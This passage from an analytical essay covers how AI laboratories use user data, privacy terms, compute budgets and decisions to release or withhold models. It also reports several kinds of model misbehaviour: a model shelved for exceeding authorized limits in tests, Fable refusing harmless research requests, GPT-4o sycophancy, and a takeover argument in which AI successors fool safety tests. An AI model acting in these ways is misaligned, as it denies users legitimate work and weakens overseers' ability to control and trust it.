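| Google | 18 months, unless the user changes this | 72 hours | The last 24 hours of chats, for up to 3 years |
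| xAI | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | The same; private chats up to 30 days | The feedback itself |

The companies make exceptions to these periods, mainly for security and legal reasons. OpenAI and xAI may also keep deleted chats that they have already separated from the user's identity.

These rules give developers the conversation around a rating, which makes the rating much easier to interpret. They also mean that a user who clicks once may agree to more than they realize. But so few people rate answers that the rules add little to the total data.

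Some other data can enter training even if the user opts out. Anthropic may train misuse-detection models on conversations that its systems flag for safety review. OpenAI makes an exception for sessions in Daybreak, a program that gives approved users access to more sensitive cybersecurity work, and says it uses these sessions to strengthen its safeguards. Google's setting doesn't stop the company from anonymizing chats and using the resulting data to improve its services.

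An opt-out also mostly affects future data. OpenAI applies it to new conversations, and GitHub stops collecting data after the user opts out. If a human reviewer has already seen a Gemini chat, Google keeps its copy for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original. Some of these paid reviewers write better responses to users' requests, and Google uses those responses to improve its models.

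### Anthropic's change of August 2025

*Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reports that Anthropic used to train on individuals' chats only if they had opted in. On August 28, 2025, Anthropic announced new terms for its Free, Pro and Max plans. The terms also cover Claude Code, its programming agent, when people use it through one of those plans.

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gives two main reasons for training on users' conversations. The data would help future models improve at skills such as coding, analysis and reasoning. The data would also make the company's systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations. Anthropic didn't publish an estimate of either benefit.

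The company described the change as giving users a choice. Existing users saw a pop-up and had until October 8 to choose a setting if they wanted to keep using Claude. Wheeler, who works for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to companies' terms, describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the new terms allow training unless the user disables it. Such a move can add more training data than a large increase in users. If, for example, 5% of users would turn a training setting on and 20% would turn it off, changing the default raises the usable share from 5% to 80%, which gives the laboratory 16 times as much data from the same users.

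Anthropic also extended the time it keeps data from 30 days to five years for people who allow training. If traffic stays steady, it could eventually hold about 61 times as many of their conversations. It won't hold that many before 2030, because the terms apply only to chats and coding sessions that people started or resumed after accepting them. Much of the older material will also be less useful by then, given how much better recent requests worked than old ones in Meta's live test. Even so, 30 days is a short time to collect, filter and train on a batch, so a somewhat longer period probably helps a lot.

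Coding sessions may be the most valuable conversations to train on, because they can contain the programmer's request, the agent's attempts, test results and the programmer's corrections. But by default, Anthropic can train on a session only if the programmer uses a personal plan rather than an employer's account.

### GitHub's change of April 2026

GitHub took a similar step with Copilot. Since April 24, 2026, it has trained on data from users of the individual Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opt out. It kept the settings of people who had already declined to share data for product improvements. The change also doesn't affect students and teachers who get the Pro plan for free, according to Heise's *Only with opt-out*.

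The data go well beyond chat messages. GitHub may collect suggestions that programmers accept or modify, the code around the cursor, comments, file names, the structure of a project and how the programmer moves through it. It doesn't train on the stored contents of private repositories, the online folders where programmers keep non-public code. But when someone uses Copilot in a private repository, the code it reads to make a suggestion may be used for training.

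GitHub can share the data with Microsoft, its parent company, but not with outside model developers for their own training. This limit matters because Copilot also offers models from other companies. The user's opt-out also applies to Microsoft, according to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026).

GitHub justified the change by citing results from training on data from employees of Microsoft, its parent company, which it had started the previous year. It reported "meaningful improvements", including higher acceptance rates in several programming languages, but didn't say how large they were. As at Tencent, internal deployment alone provided some of the benefit. GitHub argues that data from a wider range of users would improve Copilot for a wider range of work. That is plausible, but a test on Microsoft's staff can't show how much the extra variety adds.

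### What privacy policies leave out

To find out how common such terms are, King, Klyman and colleagues (*User Privacy and Large Language Models*, 2025) compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They started with each company's main policy as of May 2025, followed the links to related documents and opened new accounts to check what users would see. They then classified the terms, mainly by the principles of California's consumer privacy law.

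All six companies appeared to train on chats by default, and some kept chats indefinitely. Four appeared to include children's chats, and four appeared to include customer data from their other products. The information was often hard to find. OpenAI, for example, spread its rules over at least six documents.

The finding about Anthropic is hard to reconcile with Wheeler's account, in which the company required users to opt in until after May 2025. King and colleagues cite an August 2025 figure for ChatGPT's users, so they may have updated their description of Anthropic before publication.

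A privacy policy also shows only what a company allows itself to do. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* confirms that the company trains ChatGPT on people's conversations, but doesn't give the share it uses. When Meta filtered its chat logs, it threw out much of what it was allowed to use.

In *Layered Data, Layered Power*, Radsch (2026) argues that writing these terms is itself a source of market power. Large companies enroll their own users by default, often as a condition of a free service, while forbidding others to collect the same data. Radsch works at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, but companies' terms offer some support for her argument. Google's 2024 API terms barred customers from using Gemini to develop competing models. This prevents rivals from using distillation to copy what Gemini has learned, but only as far as Google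 can detect and prove a violation.

### What European law requires

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. The usual candidates for AI training are contract, consent and legitimate interest. Contract covers uses needed to provide the service, such as answering a question. Consent means the person opts in beforehand. A company that relies on legitimate interest doesn't have to ask first, but it needs a lawful purpose, must use only the data necessary for it, and can't override the person's rights. People can object to this use, so companies that rely on it usually offer an opt-out.

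Developers prefer legitimate interest as the legal basis for training. Google relies on a contract to answer Gemini users' requests, on legitimate interest to improve its models with their chats, and on consent to use their audio recordings. When GitHub changed its terms, it added AI development to the legitimate interests it claims for users in the EEA and UK. If regulators insisted on consent, laboratories would probably lose most of their European training data, because few people change a default setting.

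European regulators have accepted legitimate interest in principle. In June 2024, Meta postponed its plan to train on Europeans' public posts after a request from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Meta's main privacy regulator in the EU. That December, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded that legitimate interest can justify training if the developer meets the conditions above. It also said regulators could order a developer to delete unlawfully used data or the model itself.

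Meta then went ahead, announcing that from May 27, 2025, it would train on Europeans' public posts and comments and their conversations with Meta AI, but not on their private WhatsApp conversations, Fortune (2025) reported. Europeans can object through a form, and Meta excludes data from users under 18, according to BGR.

The United States has no comparable federal law. California's law gives people rights such as access and deletion but doesn't forbid companies to collect personal data. King and colleagues found that the Federal Trade Commission had made three companies delete both personal data and the algorithms they had trained on it. None of the three was a large developer of language models.

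Deleting a whole model is a drastic remedy, but removing one person's data from a finished model is very difficult. Training spreads the influence of each example across the model's weights, and a model sometimes memorizes a passage and can reproduce it word for word. In 2021, researchers led by Nicholas Carlini prompted OpenAI's GPT-2 to generate text and recovered hundreds of passages from its training data, some containing people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. Deleting a chat from a company's records doesn't remove it from a model that has already memorized it, so Anthropic promises only that it won't use a deleted conversation for future training.

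The risk that a model will repeat a user's private details depends partly on how the laboratory uses the chat. A model trained to predict the whole conversation learns to reproduce the user's words. It is less likely to memorize them if the laboratory uses the conversation only as a prompt and rewards new responses, as in RLHF, though a response may still repeat a private detail. Removing duplicates also lowers the risk, because models memorize repeated text more easily.

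### Who profits from a business customer's know-how?

Businesses worry more about losing what makes them competitive than about phone numbers. In the summer of 2026, Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, argued on CNBC that companies increasingly fear AI laboratories will end up with their "alpha", or competitive edge. Aspiring for Intelligence's *Own the Data Loop*, which reports his remarks, notes that Palantir sells an alternative. The newsletter's writers are venture investors, so they also have an interest in the start-ups they encourage to build their own data flywheels.

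OpenAI and Anthropic both say in their terms that they don't train on business customers' data by default, which contradicts the simplest version of Karp's claim. They have a commercial interest in saying so, because many companies would stop sending them confidential work if they thought the laboratories trained on it. But breaking the promise would also put their contracts with those companies at risk, and the newsletter doesn't cite any case of a laboratory breaking it.

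A company's know-how can still reach a laboratory without a breach. An employee may paste a confidential plan into a personal account, or rate an answer on a company account that still has feedback buttons enabled. A company can also agree to share its data. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* offers free daily usage to some API customers who let OpenAI train on their traffic. The larger eligible customers get up to 1 million tokens a day on the most capable models in the program and 10 million on smaller models. Smaller customers get a quarter as much. OpenAI is in effect paying for data, which suggests that it considers ordinary consumer chats an incomplete substitute. Enterprise customers can't take part, so the offer excludes some of the businesses with the most valuable know-how.

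A ban on training also doesn't prevent a laboratory from learning what its customers do. The laboratory can see from its bills and usage statistics that a certain kind of product is growing quickly, and could then build a competing one. Google's 2024 API terms, for example, treated token counts and performance measurements separately from the content of paid requests.

The newsletter advises companies to train open models on their own corrections and difficult cases. Its example is Cursor, which first relied on models such as Claude and then trained its own for code completion. When a programmer uses Claude inside another company's editor, that company sees which edits the programmer keeps, while Anthropic receives an API request that by default it can't train on. In such cases, the data flywheel belongs to the company that runs the product, and the laboratory mainly gets revenue.

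### How the usable share shrinks

An example with invented numbers shows how much difference these rules can make. A laboratory handles 100 million requests a day, of which 60 million come from businesses and API customers. A quarter of the remaining requests come from people who have opted out or are using temporary chats. Filters for privacy, safety and duplicates then remove half of the rest, which leaves 15 million requests a day for training.

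| Stage | Requests left per day | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 million | 100% |
| Without businesses and API customers | 40 million | 40% |
| Without opt-outs and temporary chats | 30 million | 30% |
| After filtering | 15 million | 15% |

Ratings from people who have opted out barely change the total. If they rate one answer in a thousand, their 10 million requests produce 10,000 ratings. If each rating adds a conversation of five requests, the laboratory gains 50,000 requests, about 0.3% of the 15 million it already has.

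If the laboratory's business traffic doubles, its total traffic grows by 60%, to 160 million requests a day. It still has only 15 million to train on, so the usable share falls to about 9%. This growth brings in revenue but adds nothing to the loop gain through training data. A rival with 50 million requests a day, less than a third as many, could have more training data. If 90% of its requests came from individuals, almost 17 million would be usable under the same assumptions.

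For common requests, this may not matter much, since fifteen million requests a day is 300 times the number of examples in Tencent's training set for code completion. The shortage is more serious for specialized professional work. If one request in 10,000 concerns chip design, the laboratory receives 10,000 chip-design requests a day. But if 90% of those come from businesses, only 1,000 remain, and the same opt-outs and filters reduce these to 375. The laboratory would probably have to pay chip designers to supply the rest.

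## Do these benefits give laboratories reason to release their best models widely?

A laboratory with a strong new model can sell access to anyone, offer the model only inside its own products, limit it to chosen partners or keep it for its own staff. Wide release brings in revenue, user data and reports of faults, and may improve the laboratory's reputation. It also gives rivals outputs to copy, exposes the model to misuse and takes up processors that researchers could have used. Revenue is the best documented of the benefits, and the value of user data is much less well documented.

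### Revenue that pays for compute

Friar's loop, in which revenue buys compute and compute produces better models, was hard to check until Anthropic published its accounts. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, up from $2.33 billion. Serving customers accounted for $2.38 billion of this, so for each dollar of serving costs, Anthropic received

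16.3 / 2.38 ≈ $6.80

in revenue and spent

8.95 / 2.38 ≈ $3.80

on compute and infrastructure of all kinds. Each dollar spent on serving therefore went with another $2.80 of computing, mostly for research and training. Customers paid for nearly all of it, since Anthropic's operating loss for the half-year was only $693 million. The net loss of $80.7 billion that Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports is mostly an accounting charge. It arose because Anthropic's valuation had increased the worth of notes that investors can exchange for shares.

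These averages hide large differences between customers. About 250 organizations spend $10 million or more a year with Anthropic, while a free user only costs it money.

Investors also pay for compute, and they are more likely to do so if revenue is growing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. But he puts its commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion, so it will need far more money from customers, investors or both.

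A laboratory with fast-growing revenue can still outbid other users for a larger share of the world's AI chips, at least for a while. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories at Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

### What serving customers takes from research

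Processors serving customers can't train the next model at the same time. The table shows how two laboratories have divided their compute. The 2024 figures come from press reports collected by Epoch AI, the 2025 estimate from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the Anthropic figures from the company's filing, as reported by Tom's Hardware.

| Laboratory and period | Serving customers | Research and training |
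|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $1.8 billion (31%) | $4 billion (69%) |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $2.38 billion (27%) | at least $5.93 billion (66%) |

If OpenAI had closed ChatGPT and its other services at the end of 2025 and given all its processors to researchers, their compute would have doubled. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, a rate that doubles it every six months. OpenAI would therefore have gained about six months of growth in research compute and lost revenue that helps pay for further growth.

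Research can also gain compute while its share of the total falls. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 386,000 Nvidia H100 processors at the end of 2024 to about 1.7 million a year later. If the shares in the table apply to these totals, the capacity used for research and training grew from the equivalent of about 270,000 H100s to about 870,000.

Withholding a model wouldn't free all the processors that serve it, either. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft also host laboratories' models for their own customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* points out that a laboratory may be unable to reassign those companies' processors to research.

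The conflict could worsen if researchers' use keeps growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that spending by OpenAI's researchers on coding agents was doubling roughly every month. If such use took 1% of a laboratory's compute today and the total stayed the same, it would take 64% after six months. Unless this growth slows soon, it will start to take compute from customers.

### A short time at the top

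A laboratory can charge the most for a model while no rival has one as good. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI took in $6 billion from August to December 2025, when GPT-5 and its update GPT-5.1 were its flagship models, and spent $4 billion on compute to serve customers. The $6 billion covers all of OpenAI's products, and many subscribers would have paid for the previous model too, so only part of it was due to GPT-5.

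If a model leads for only five months, a two-month delay in releasing it can use up 40% of that lead. Waiting postpones distillation, because rivals can't copy outputs they haven't seen, but it doesn't stop their own research. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that open competitors need 6 to 12 months to catch up. Epoch AI measured a similar gap in cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in October 2026.

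### Where user data ranks

OpenAI doesn't need nearly as many users as ChatGPT has for training data, even though the free version looks like the clearest case of a company giving away a product to collect data. ChatGPT serves around a billion people, most of whom presumably pay nothing. Even for a signal as rare as Meta's hearts, 1% of its traffic would supply enough messages in four days to train a predictor. More traffic helps with rare subjects and with A/B tests of tiny improvements, but these benefits hardly justify the cost of serving the other 99%.

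OpenAI has also given free users a cheap, fast model by default. If it mainly wanted to learn from its best model's successes and failures, it would have given more of them that model. The free service makes more sense as a way to win subscribers, get people into the habit of using it, and build an audience that OpenAI can earn money from later.

Laboratories want more data from users. Anthropic and GitHub changed their terms to get it, and OpenAI offers some API customers free usage in exchange for theirs. But much of Anthropic's growth comes from businesses that use Claude for software and office work. Anthropic doesn't train on their conversations by default, so its most valuable customers are largely the ones who contribute the least data.

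| Reason to release | Best evidence | Could a narrower release achieve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Anthropic's accounts | Only in part |
| Selling while the model leads | Rivals catch up within months | Only in part |
| Discovery of faults | Users noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy after internal tests had failed to stop it | Often |
| User data | Meta's gain from recent requests, Cursor's live training | Often |
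| Reputation | Little direct evidence | Yes, through demonstrations and outside tests |

Discovering faults ranks slightly above collecting training data because it is harder to replace. A laboratory can't pay annotators to look for a problem that nobody has thought of. If models could keep learning while in use, user data might rank higher.

### Cursor and the fear of copying

SpaceX's purchase of Cursor is a good test of how much companies value user data, because Cursor has a lot of it and has shown how to train on it. SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026. In April, it got an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion, and it completed the purchase on August 14.

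Neither SpaceX nor Cursor gave user data as its main reason for the acquisition. SpaceX had praised Cursor's "distribution to expert software engineers", according to Associated Press' *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). Cursor wanted compute and said a shortage had held back its own models, according to The Decoder's *Musk's SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to fix xAI's coding gap*. When the deal closed, Cursor (2026) again emphasized access to SpaceX's processors. The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that xAI had lost dozens of engineers and data training staff, and that Cursor's annualized revenue had reached $3 billion by the end of April.

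Data was still part of the partnership, since the companies had said in May that they would train a model on both companies' data. It is difficult to tell how much SpaceX paid for the data, because investors had been planning to value Cursor at $50 billion before the deal, and the extra $10 billion had to cover control of the company as well as anything its staff and data were worth to SpaceX in particular.

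Two weeks after the purchase, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on November 12. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* gives distrust as the reason. OpenAI said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The violation was distillation, which Musk called standard industry practice, according to the newsletter article *Access Revoked*.

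OpenAI had little user data to lose by leaving Cursor, because it received only API requests from it. It also had little traffic to lose. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* quotes Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, as saying that OpenAI's models handled about 5% of Cursor's traffic. SpaceX, however, might have gained a great deal from OpenAI's outputs. The cutoff would still have let programmers use OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts.

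Anthropic had already made similar decisions. In June 2025, it restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude amid reports that OpenAI might buy the company, and two months later it revoked OpenAI's access. OpenAI's caution in withdrawing from Cursor, however, gave Anthropic a chance to sell more, and Anthropic promised more compute for Claude there the same day OpenAI announced its withdrawal.

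OpenAI then changed its mind. It extended Cursor's access past the November deadline and announced a new agreement on December 2, by which time Cursor had become Grok Build. The agreement covers the GPT-6 family, including Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model, and has stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. OpenAI hasn't fully explained the reversal. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays TechCrunch's guess that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its stock-market listing, which would fit the rest of the evidence.

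### Two models that their developers held back

Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026. Four months later, it had given a limited group of partners access but still hadn't released the model to the public. This was a voluntary safety measure, so Anthropic was willing to give up some revenue and user data to reduce risk.

The sacrifice may have been small, though. Anthropic's revenue from April to June was $11.6 billion, about two and a half times the roughly $4.7 billion of the previous three months, even though Mythos, its strongest model, was mostly unavailable. Anthropic was still selling and updating other strong models. The revenue figures don't show what would have happened if it had stopped improving those models, or how much more it would have earned by releasing Mythos widely.

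Governments can also delay a release. The United States placed export controls on Claude Fable, another Anthropic model, and restricted the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Neither delay lasted. OpenAI was offering GPT-5.6 Sol to paying ChatGPT users by August, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September, as 9to5Mac reported in *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model* (2026). It is unclear whether Mythos Preview ever became generally available.

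OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra was different because the problem was the model's own behavior. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but shelved it after it didn't reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests, according to a September Reuters report, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Grok Build's December list of models included the original Astra and Sol 6.2, but Reuters' account of the agreement doesn't mention GPT-6.1 Astra, so its current status is uncertain.

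In this case, the laboratory found a serious fault without help from the public. Releasing the model might have revealed more faults and produced useful training data, but OpenAI evidently didn't think those benefits were worth the risk. It also had other GPT-6 models to sell in the meantime. Both cases suggest that safety concerns can outweigh the benefits of release for at least a few months, especially when the laboratory has a good alternative on sale.

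### Will the best models stay inside?

Some forecasters expect laboratories to keep their best models to themselves for longer. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that the decision depends on the size of a laboratory's lead. A laboratory far ahead can sell access at a high price. If several laboratories are tied, prices fall, and the money goes to whoever builds the best products. A laboratory with a narrow lead might therefore do best to stop selling its newest model through the API and use it to build products that rivals can't match.

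The newsletter presents this as possible rather than likely. The plan would probably destroy much of the laboratory's API revenue, and Altman has rejected the idea, saying of advanced AI that he wants "to put that in everyone's hands". Ordinary people would still use the model through the laboratory's products, which could even increase the supply of training data, since API requests are usually off limits for training. The data flywheel is therefore a better reason to release a product than to sell API access to the model behind it.

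The forum essay on profits goes further and predicts that laboratories will use their models to run their own businesses, such as trading firms or drug developers. In trading, an advantage is worth more if nobody else has it, because two firms that can predict the same price change compete away part of the profit and split the rest. A laboratory might therefore earn less by selling its best model to every trading firm than by keeping the model for its own trading.

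This could be true of trading but not of a laboratory's whole business. The essay puts the industry's net trading revenue at about $200 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue from April to June was equivalent to about $46 billion a year, so it would have to capture nearly a quarter of that trading revenue just to replace its existing sales. Anthropic could also trade with its best model for a few months and then release it. The essay's evidence that laboratories are already moving this way is weak. It mentions rumors of internal trading at one laboratory and Anthropic's purchase of Coefficient Bio, which could help with drug discovery.

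The strongest reason for a laboratory not to release a model may be that the model helps build the next one. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that AI that improves AI is central to the company's business plan, and that the company will lose to rivals without it. A model that greatly speeds up research might be worth more to the laboratory than to any customer. But the laboratory can use a model internally and sell it at the same time, so this is a reason to withhold the model only if compute is scarce or rivals would benefit from the model too.

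*Model access for third-parties* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, expects public models to be about 3 to 6 months behind the best internal ones. It predicts that the delay will grow, mainly because governments will become more involved and models will need more checks. The author also thinks it more likely than not that laboratories won't widely release AI that surpasses human AI researchers until they have built superintelligence.

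The same delay would matter more if progress accelerated. In a forecasting model the post uses as an example, the best AI makes software research 84 times faster in February 2029. An AI three months older would make it only 9 times faster, and one six months older 3.3 times faster. These numbers are highly speculative, and the author expects them to overstate the gap for outside researchers, whose work is often harder for AI to speed up than software development.

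A commenter objected that laboratories can't keep their revenue growing exponentially without releasing better models. The author replied that existing models could spread to more users, that investors could see private demonstrations, and that companies could find other sources of income. Anthropic's growth while it withheld Mythos offers some support for the reply, but that period lasted only a few months. The author put the chance that the Mythos generation would be the last one sold widely at about 10%.

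Competition discourages laboratories from keeping their best models private permanently, as long as several have models of similar strength. If one stops selling its best model, its customers can go to another, as Anthropic's offer to Cursor showed. The events of 2026 look more like a delay of some months than a lasting retreat from public release. A laboratory with a much larger lead would have less to fear from competitors and might keep its best model private.

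### Could delaying public release raise the risk?

*Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), a post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that withholding a possibly dangerous model from the public until tests show it is safe can backfire if the laboratory keeps using it internally. The group worries about AI taking over, either to pursue its own goals or on behalf of a few people.

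The argument is that checking models only before public release would be too late. A laboratory might use one AI to develop a more capable successor, and the first AI's goals would influence the successor's. By the time the laboratory considered releasing a successor that could take over, the crucial mistake might already have happened inside the company. The successor might also appear safe in tests or persuade people to release it.

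Delaying release also leaves the public and governments knowing less about what AI can do, so they have less time to prepare. It further concentrates power in the few companies that have the best models, and outside safety researchers have to work with weaker ones. The post's author thinks that giving access to a small group of partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos, misses most of the benefits of wide release, and recommends against delaying public release unless the laboratory also slows down development and internal use.

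The post acknowledges that delaying public release probably reduces the risk of misuse in the short term, because release gives criminals and terrorists access too. Over one to five years, the effect is less clear, because early releases also help defenders prepare. The author considers the risk of misuse quite low for models at the level of Mythos but expects real trade-offs with later ones.

Another objection, which the author calls plausibly the biggest, is that rivals could use a public model for their own AI research or distill its outputs. This would speed up AI progress and shrink the leading laboratory's advantage, leaving it less room to slow down for safety. Laboratories can try to block such uses, and Anthropic has begun to, but the blocks also affect legitimate work. Commenters on the LessWrong post reported that Fable had refused harmless research requests.

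Delaying public release might also be a first step towards delaying internal use, so it could help even if it does harm on its own. The author is "far from confident" about the overall balance. The argument about takeover is the most speculative part because it depends on how an AI's goals pass to its successor. The simpler point, that a ban on public release leaves internal use untouched, doesn't depend on that argument.

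Many existing and proposed rules focus on public release. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish an assessment of catastrophic risks before they deploy a frontier model publicly. Legal liability could also discourage public release, because a model is more likely to harm customers once they can use it. Such rules may be worthwhile, but they make internal use relatively more attractive.

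### Giving away the weights

A laboratory can also publish a model's weights so that others can run the model on their own computers. This is the widest kind of release, but the laboratory may get no usage data from it. Moonshot AI published Kimi K2.5, Cursor built Composer 2 on it, and Cursor's users then produced data for Cursor. A developer of open models gets users' conversations only if people also use its own app or API, as many do with DeepSeek.

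Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, use a mathematical model to study when openness is profitable. An established developer licenses its AI model to a company that adapts it and sells an application. In the second period, a new rival offers that company an alternative. Openness makes the developer's model cheaper to adapt at first, but it also makes the rival's model cheaper to adapt later. The application company has the data flywheel. The more people use its application, the better it learns to work with the original developer's model, which makes switching more expensive.

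Suppose openness is η, the company earns θ per unit of use and pays the developer w, and c sets the cost of adaptation. If the company considers only the first period, the amount of adaptation that maximizes its profit, which in this model equals the amount of use, is

Q = (θ − w)(1 + η) / 2c

In the second period, experience divides the cost of adapting the original model by 1 + kQ, where k is the strength of the flywheel. Openness divides the cost of adapting the rival's model by 1 + η. If the two models are otherwise equal, the company stays with the original when kQ is greater than η. Writing K for k(θ − w) / 2c, this condition becomes

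K(1 + η) > η

With K at 0.4, the company stays if openness is 0.5, since 0.6 is more than 0.5, but leaves if openness is 1, since 0.8 is less than 1. The developer therefore has a reason to be less open. If K is 1 or more, the company stays however open the model is, so the developer can open it and benefit from faster adoption. If K is close to zero, the developer can hardly keep the company, so it may as well open the model and charge a high price while it can.

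Xu and colleagues find that developers prefer openness when the flywheel is weak or very strong, but not when it is in between. They also find that a law requiring full openness could backfire, because a developer with a strong flywheel might raise its price, and companies building on its model would invest less in their applications. One weakness is that they assume developers can charge for each use of an open model. In reality, people who download free weights often pay the developer nothing.

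*Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) studies 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI. It estimates that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. It attributes the rest of the incentive to future benefits, because outside developers who build on an open model produce training recipes, bug reports and other knowledge that can improve its successor.

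The estimated benefit is modest for a typical model. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, a hundred additional outside developers are associated with an improvement of 0.05 in the next model. The average model in this part of the study had only about 24, which implies an improvement of about 0.012. The estimate rests on 62 pairs of successive models and is only weakly significant. It is also based on the number of developers who built on a model, not on conversations or ratings, so it can't show that usage data came back to the laboratory.

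The conclusion about long-term motives is less certain still. Jamison and Yu couldn't observe the cost of openness, so they chose values that made their model match what companies had done. They then inferred how much companies must care about the future. If the real costs were lower, immediate benefits might explain more of the decision. Companies may also publish weights for reasons the model doesn't include, such as weakening a competitor that depends on selling access.

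The study also suggests that openness becomes less attractive as models improve. Openness increases adoption of weaker models, but the estimated effect falls to zero at a quality of about 0.43 and is negative above that, perhaps because few people can run the largest models themselves. A laboratory near the frontier also gives up more revenue by publishing weights. The laboratories with the best models would lose much of the revenue from wide release and most of the usage data if they published their weights.

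## Would models that learn on the job change the pace of AI progress?

Today, a model changes only when its developer retrains it. Users' reactions go into a shared training run, and the copy each user talks to stays the same until the next version replaces it. This is true even of Cursor's five-hour cycle. With continual learning, a model would keep learning skills from its work after release, as a new employee does, and its developer could combine what all its copies had learned.

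Today's models adapt within a conversation. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025), who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, describes writing essays with a model one passage at a time. Its suggestions were bad until he rewrote a paragraph and showed it the result. They then improved, but the model lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended. A saved summary helps only partly, because it leaves things out. Patel compares working this way to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes.

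### The case for pooling

Patel expects continual learning to make AI far more valuable, because copies of a model could work in every job in the economy and combine what they learn in a single model, which people can't do. He thinks such a model might quickly become a superintelligence without any further improvement in algorithms, and calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion".

A million copies that each work for one hour collect about 500 working years of experience. The value of that experience depends on how much the lessons overlap. Suppose the copies all do the same job and each doubling of experience helps by the same amount, as was roughly true of searches at Bing. The first thousand copies then provide half the benefit of the full million, because reaching a thousand takes about ten doublings and reaching a million takes about twenty. If the copies do different jobs,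 their lessons overlap less and the later copies add more.

Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who went on to lead Safe Superintelligence, shares part of this view. In a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he imagined releasing "a superintelligent 15-year-old" that would learn to be a programmer or a doctor by trial and error. Patel brought up pooling and asked whether wide deployment would cause an intelligence explosion. Sutskever replied that very rapid economic growth was possible but hard to predict, because the world is big and parts of it move at different speeds.

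Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI needs a new source of data because models have used up most of the human data that could improve them. They want agents to learn from long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on the consequences of their actions instead of an expert's opinion of those actions beforehand. A cooking assistant that suggests a cake recipe, for example, would learn from whether people liked the cake. Users' feedback would adjust which consequences count, so a little human data could guide a lot of learning.

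Silver and Sutton's argument supports learning from experience more than it supports wide deployment. One of their main examples is AlphaProof, a program that proves theorems. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker, without any customers.

Wide deployment would speed up progress as Patel describes only if something can judge which attempts succeeded and lessons from one job help with others. The developer also has to combine those lessons without destroying the model's older skills, and customers have to let it do so.

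### Can a model tell which attempts succeeded?

In *Learning through Discernment*, Sirisilp Kongsilp tested this over 127 runs with two small versions of the open model Qwen3, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Each day the model worked on 30 tasks, and at night it trained on the attempts a judge had accepted. Training changed only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model.

Most runs used the smaller model and WebShop, a simulated shop where the model searches for and buys a product. The table shows average scores out of 100 after 14 days, with simulated customers who reacted plainly to the result.

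| Who decided what the model learned from | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's true score | 63.2 |
| The customer's stated verdict, always read correctly | 41.6 |
| The model itself | 27.0 |
| The model itself, after hearing the customer | 23.1 |
| Nobody (no learning) | 14.2 |

Models that judged their own work averaged scores of 45 to 55 after a week, then lost most of the gain. In five year-long runs, models that judged their own work after hearing from the customer ended at an average of 5. A single run that used the true score ended the year at 61, so a small model can keep a skill through a year of training if its lessons are correct.

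The skill was simple, though, as the model had mostly learned to press the "Buy Now" button. Before any training, it completed a purchase in only 19% of the test tasks. After training with the true score as judge, this rose to 99%, but the products it bought matched the requests no better than before.

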